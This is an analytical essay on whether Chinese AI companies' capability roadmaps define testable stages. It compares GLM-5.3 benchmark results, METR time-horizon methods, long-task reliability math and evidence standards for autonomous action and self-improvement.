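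### Four requirements for a testable stage

A claim to have reached a stage is testable if two people who disagree about it could run the same test and accept the result. They would need to settle four things beforehand:

- *The task set.* On Terminal Bench, which tests work through a computer's command line, GLM-5.3 scored 88.2 per cent on version 2.1 and 28.3 per cent on version 3.0. A score means little without the list of tasks.
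- *The success rate.* An agent that books the right flight six times out of ten can book flights in some sense, but few people would let it.
- *The human help allowed.* If a person corrects an agent every ten minutes, some of the credit belongs to that person.
- *A rule for uneven performance.* A model that succeeds at 95 per cent of tasks in nine fields and 5 per cent in a tenth has an average of 86 per cent. It passes a test that requires an average of 80 and fails one that requires 80 in every field.

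None of the Chinese roadmaps meets all four requirements.

| Roadmap | Task set | Success rate | Human help | Uneven performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, December 2024 | A Turing test for level 1, without conditions | None | Not stated | No rule |
| Zhipu, August 2026 | Kinds of work, without a list of tasks | "Enough" reliability for Co-work, without a number | Professional review for Co-work, no supervision for Autonomous AI | Places some fields separately, but has no rule for combining them |
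| Alibaba | None | None | People set the goals in stage 2 | No rule |
| StepFun | One example product per stage | None | Not stated | No rule |
| MiniMax | A generalised Turing test for AGI, none for the levels | None | Not stated | No rule |

Zhipu's August ladder comes closest to setting out stages that can be tested. Its Co-work step would become testable if the company said, for example, that lawyers must accept 90 per cent of 200 contracts after reviewing each for no more than ten minutes. The Coding step needs more work because its threshold, results that someone can verify, describes a kind of task rather than how well the model does it. Code Bench may also be deliberately hard, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed only 39.5 per cent of it.

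Other claims that a stage has been reached are harder to make testable. Eddie Wu's statement that the industry is in Alibaba's second stage is true if a few agents that finish short jobs are enough, and no number of failures would refute it. The "breakthroughs" Jiang Daxin claims in all three of StepFun's stages could be large or small. Luo Fuli of Xiaomi said that AGI had been achieved, but nobody can test that without her definition of AGI. Official praise is also hard to test. Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026) credits the model with "internationally leading performance" in coding and long tasks but gives no score.

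In its latest claim, Zhipu measures intelligence by parameter count, which is unusual. On 23 November 2026 the company announced GLM-5.4, which runs 28 of its layers twice to get more processing from about 750 billion parameters (Mynavi News, *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か*, 2026). Zhipu said that the model's intelligence reaches the level of a model with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters (罗, *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域*, 2026). But models of that size vary a great deal. GLM-5.3, which also has about 750 billion parameters, had already beaten Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on some tests and lost to it on others, so by a generous reading Zhipu had reached this level one model earlier.

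### What GLM-5.3 can do

When Zhipu announced GLM-5.4, it had not yet released the weights or offered API access, so GLM-5.3 is the better model to examine. The scores below come from Zhipu's model description, *GLM-5.3*, and are percentages except in the last row.

| Test | Kind of work | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Who tested GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Command-line tasks | 88.2 | 81.0 | 88.8 | Zhipu |
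| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 66.9 | 46.2 | 72.7 | Zhipu |
| Toolathlon Verified | Use of many software tools | 73.0 | 59.9 | 74.9 | The benchmark's official service |
| AutomationBench | Workflows in business software | 48.2 | 26.2 | 45.8 | Zhipu |
| Agents' Last Exam | 105 tasks with limits of up to eight hours | 28.5 | 23.8 | 28.6 | Zhipu, with the official scoring |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Agentic knowledge work | 1,769 | 1,508 | 1,730 | Artificial Analysis |

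GDPval-AA uses an Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B in a comparison is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the two ratings. GLM-5.3 would therefore beat GLM-5.2 about 82 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 56 per cent of the time. This is useful independent support for Zhipu's claim of a large improvement. It does not show how often the work was good enough to use, because a model can win most comparisons by being the least bad.

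The results on longer tasks are weaker. GLM-5.3 completed little more than a quarter of the tasks in Terminal Bench 3.0, which allowed up to 600 turns and ten hours per task. It scored 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, whose tasks include building a compiler. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reported that GLM-5.2 had reached only half the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on that test. Zhipu removed some of SWE-Marathon's original checks against cheating because they rejected valid solutions, and had a language model inspect the work instead. That may well have been fairer to GLM-5.3, but it makes the score harder to compare with other people's results.

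The outside firm Proximal ran another coding test, FrontierSWE, and gave GLM-5.3 a "dominance score" of 78.1. The name suggests that the score measures how the model compares with others, not the percentage of projects it completed successfully.

GLM-5.3's performance also varies within a single field. It succeeded on 84.5 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, but in ExploitGym, a test of exploiting them, it succeeded on 130 of 869 tasks (about 15 per cent) within six hours. DeepLearning.AI's article gives its accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, as 34 per cent, well below other top models.

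### Where GLM-5.3 falls on four companies' schemes

The same results put GLM-5.3 in quite different places.

| Scheme | Most defensible placement | What is missing for a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, December 2024 | Level 3, tool use | Evidence that the model can teach itself |
| Zhipu, August 2026 | Between Coding and Co-work, as the company says | Evidence that professionals review its work and do not redo it |
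| Alibaba | Early in stage 2, autonomous action | Learning from its own experience in the world |
| OpenAI | Level 2, reasoners | Reliable work for a user over several days |
| DeepMind, 2023 | Emerging AGI, possibly higher | A comparison with skilled adults on most kinds of task |

GLM-5.3 is an agent by Zhipu's older definition and by Alibaba's, since it uses tools and writes programs to reach a goal. OpenAI's definition requires an agent to work for several days, and the longest of these tests stops after ten hours, so they can't show whether GLM-5.3 meets it. The model's score of about 92 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, is good evidence that it has reached OpenAI's second level. Two people could therefore agree on what GLM-5.3 can do and still disagree about whether it has reached level 2 or level 3.

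DeepMind's scheme defines its levels as percentiles of skilled adults, but most benchmark scores are not percentiles. GLM-5.3 scored 28.5 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which would be above the median professional if that person would score 20 per cent, but far below if they would score 60 per cent. The model is probably at least Competent at some kinds of coding, but this score alone cannot establish that.

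None of the benchmarks in the table show whether a model has reached a given stage in Zhipu's newest set of stages. A law firm could test whether GLM-5.3 has reached Co-work by timing its lawyers with and without the model. If a contract that takes them five hours to write alone still takes four with the model, they are mostly redoing its work, whereas twenty minutes would suggest they are mostly reviewing it.

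### Reliability over long tasks

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long tasks. If the steps are independent, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and nobody corrects its errors, its chance of finishing an *n*-step task is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
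| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Zhipu said in 2024 that its phone agent could complete tasks of several dozen steps, but without a success rate, the claim could describe an agent that usually finishes such tasks or one that finished once. To complete a 50-step task nine times out of ten, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.8 per cent per step.

Real agents can do much better than the formula predicts if they notice and fix their mistakes. If a model gets 95 per cent of steps right and fixes nine in ten of its errors, only 0.5 per cent of steps stay wrong, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 8 to 78 per cent.

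The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* describes a demonstration in which Zhipu asked GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the series, to speed up a database. The model made more than 6,000 tool calls over 600 rounds. If any wrong call had ruined the task, a model that got 99.9 per cent of calls right would have had a 0.25 per cent chance of finishing. But GLM-5.1 could discard a change that made the database slower and try another.

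GLM-5.1 reached 21,500 queries per second, about six times the previous best, which Claude Opus 4.6 had set in a run of only 50 rounds. Because GLM-5.1 had unlimited attempts, the demonstration is good evidence that it could keep making progress, but not that it was better than Claude. Zhipu also ran the demonstration internally, and one successful run isn't enough to estimate how often the model would succeed.

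Vending Bench 2 is an independent test that rewards steady performance by having a model run a simulated vending-machine business. Zhipu reports in its description of *GLM-5* that the evaluator Andon Labs ran the test separately. GLM-5 finished with US$4,432, compared with US$2,377 for its predecessor, GLM-4.7, and US$5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An advantage of scoring in dollars is that a costly mistake counts for more than a trivial one.

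### How METR measures a time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It estimates the remaining times in other ways.
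2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A curve of this kind can be written as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and *b* = 1, the model would succeed at half of two-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be only 30 minutes.

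The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, not by how long the AI works. Zhipu had GLM-5.1 spend eight hours building a Linux-style desktop, but this does not mean the model has an eight-hour horizon, because a person might have needed two days or two weeks for the same job.

Time-horizon estimates can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to find its upper limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The shape of the curve also affects the estimate. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks of one to two hours,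 yet its 50 per cent horizon was 59 minutes because failing every task of two to four hours pulled the whole curve down.

METR's log of time-horizon updates contains few Chinese models and, as of May 2026, none from the GLM series. METR added DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in June, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking that month and found it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. These measurements are too old to place GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. In January 2026, METR replaced its task set with the larger one in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which includes no Chinese models, according to the forum user louismegatron (*louismegatron's shortform*).

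Running a model twice helps less than louismegatron assumed in arguing, from the older data, that Chinese models could match the best Western ones this way. Two independent attempts with a 50 per cent chance each would succeed at least once 75 per cent of the time, but attempts at the same task are not independent. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third. If it succeeds half the time on the rest, a second attempt raises its total from 50 to only 58 per cent. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked.

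### The gap between open and closed models

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, while the strongest American ones are closed. In *On Kimi K3* (July 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six months. He added that its preliminary, unofficial score on the Epoch Capabilities Index exactly matched the trend for Chinese models, which is some evidence against a sudden leap.

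Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing against other models differs between two indexes. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days on one index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it was still 11 to 12 points behind the leaders.

Artificial Analysis almost certainly changed its index after July, so earlier and later scores can't be compared to tell whether the gap has grown. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reported that Kimi K3 was only three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July. K3 scored 57 then, but the newer K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47. A single model's score can also shift slightly. GLM-5.2 scored 51 at its release and 53 in August, when Business Standard's *China's Z.ai to rival Anthropic, OpenAI in coding with new AI model* appeared.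 A company that defined a stage as "50 points on the index" could therefore reach it or lose it without changing its model.

All these gaps are between particular models on particular tasks. GLM-5.3 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench, level with it on Agents' Last Exam and six points behind on DeepSWE. The gaps also don't measure how far a company has moved along a roadmap. If an American model is six months ahead but also early in Alibaba's second stage, a Chinese company could catch up with it and be no closer to the third stage.

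### Evidence for autonomous action

The standard below for a convincing claim of autonomous action is an inference from existing evaluations, and its exact numbers are a matter of judgement.

An outside evaluator would choose private tasks in several fields, each of which takes a skilled person at least a day. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's private test of long office tasks, could be a starting point. The tasks should also include some difficulties of real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several that METR's tasks mostly lack, such as dealing with other agents, using limited resources and facing consequences for mistakes.

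The agent would have to complete 80 per cent of the tasks in every field on its first attempt. It could ask questions, but the evaluator would record how much human time the answers took. GLM-5.3 would almost certainly fail, as would GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 completes less than half of the tasks in AutomationBench and under a third of those in Agents' Last Exam. The evidence supports Wu's claim that autonomous action has begun, but not a claim that the stage is nearly complete.

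Records of real use would be a valuable check on any such test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines data on research tasks inside two American companies. The tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success were about nine minutes long at Google and, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Some of the difference comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows a project can be up to ten times as fast as the contractors METR times. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark horizons would still be three or four times as long. Zhipu and Alibaba could publish the same kind of record for their own engineers.

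### Evidence for self-improvement

A claim of self-improvement needs evidence that the model caused the improvement. PostTrainBench provides some of this evidence by testing whether an agent with a GPU can improve small models through further training. GLM-5.3's score of 39.8 shows some skill at AI research, but improving a small model is much easier than improving GLM-5.3 itself.

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed about 16 hours, or roughly US$2,500, for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models could each spend up to US$10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to US$3,300. The best model gained about 1.5 per cent, whereas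 people would have gained about 4 per cent for US$10,000 at that rate. If the horizon kept rising on work closer to a company's main models, that would be good evidence that AI could take over its own development.

The strongest evidence would be a controlled comparison. This, too, is an inference from existing evaluations:

1. A company starts two development runs from the same model, with equal staff, chips and data.
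2. The model helps to develop its successor in only one of them.
3. An outside evaluator compares the two successors on unseen tasks.
4. The company repeats the comparison over several generations and publishes each gain.

The first three steps would show whether the model had helped, and the fourth would show whether its help was growing. To support a claim that the model improved *itself*, the company would also have to show that people had not chosen the successful changes.

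Without such a comparison, even an unusually thorough investigation can leave the cause in dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

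Running two full-size development programmes would be very expensive. A cheaper alternative would be for Alibaba to repeat Qwen3.8-Max's month of training with only the other techniques that contributed to the higher score. It could then publish the difference in scores, along with the score after each of the original cycles.
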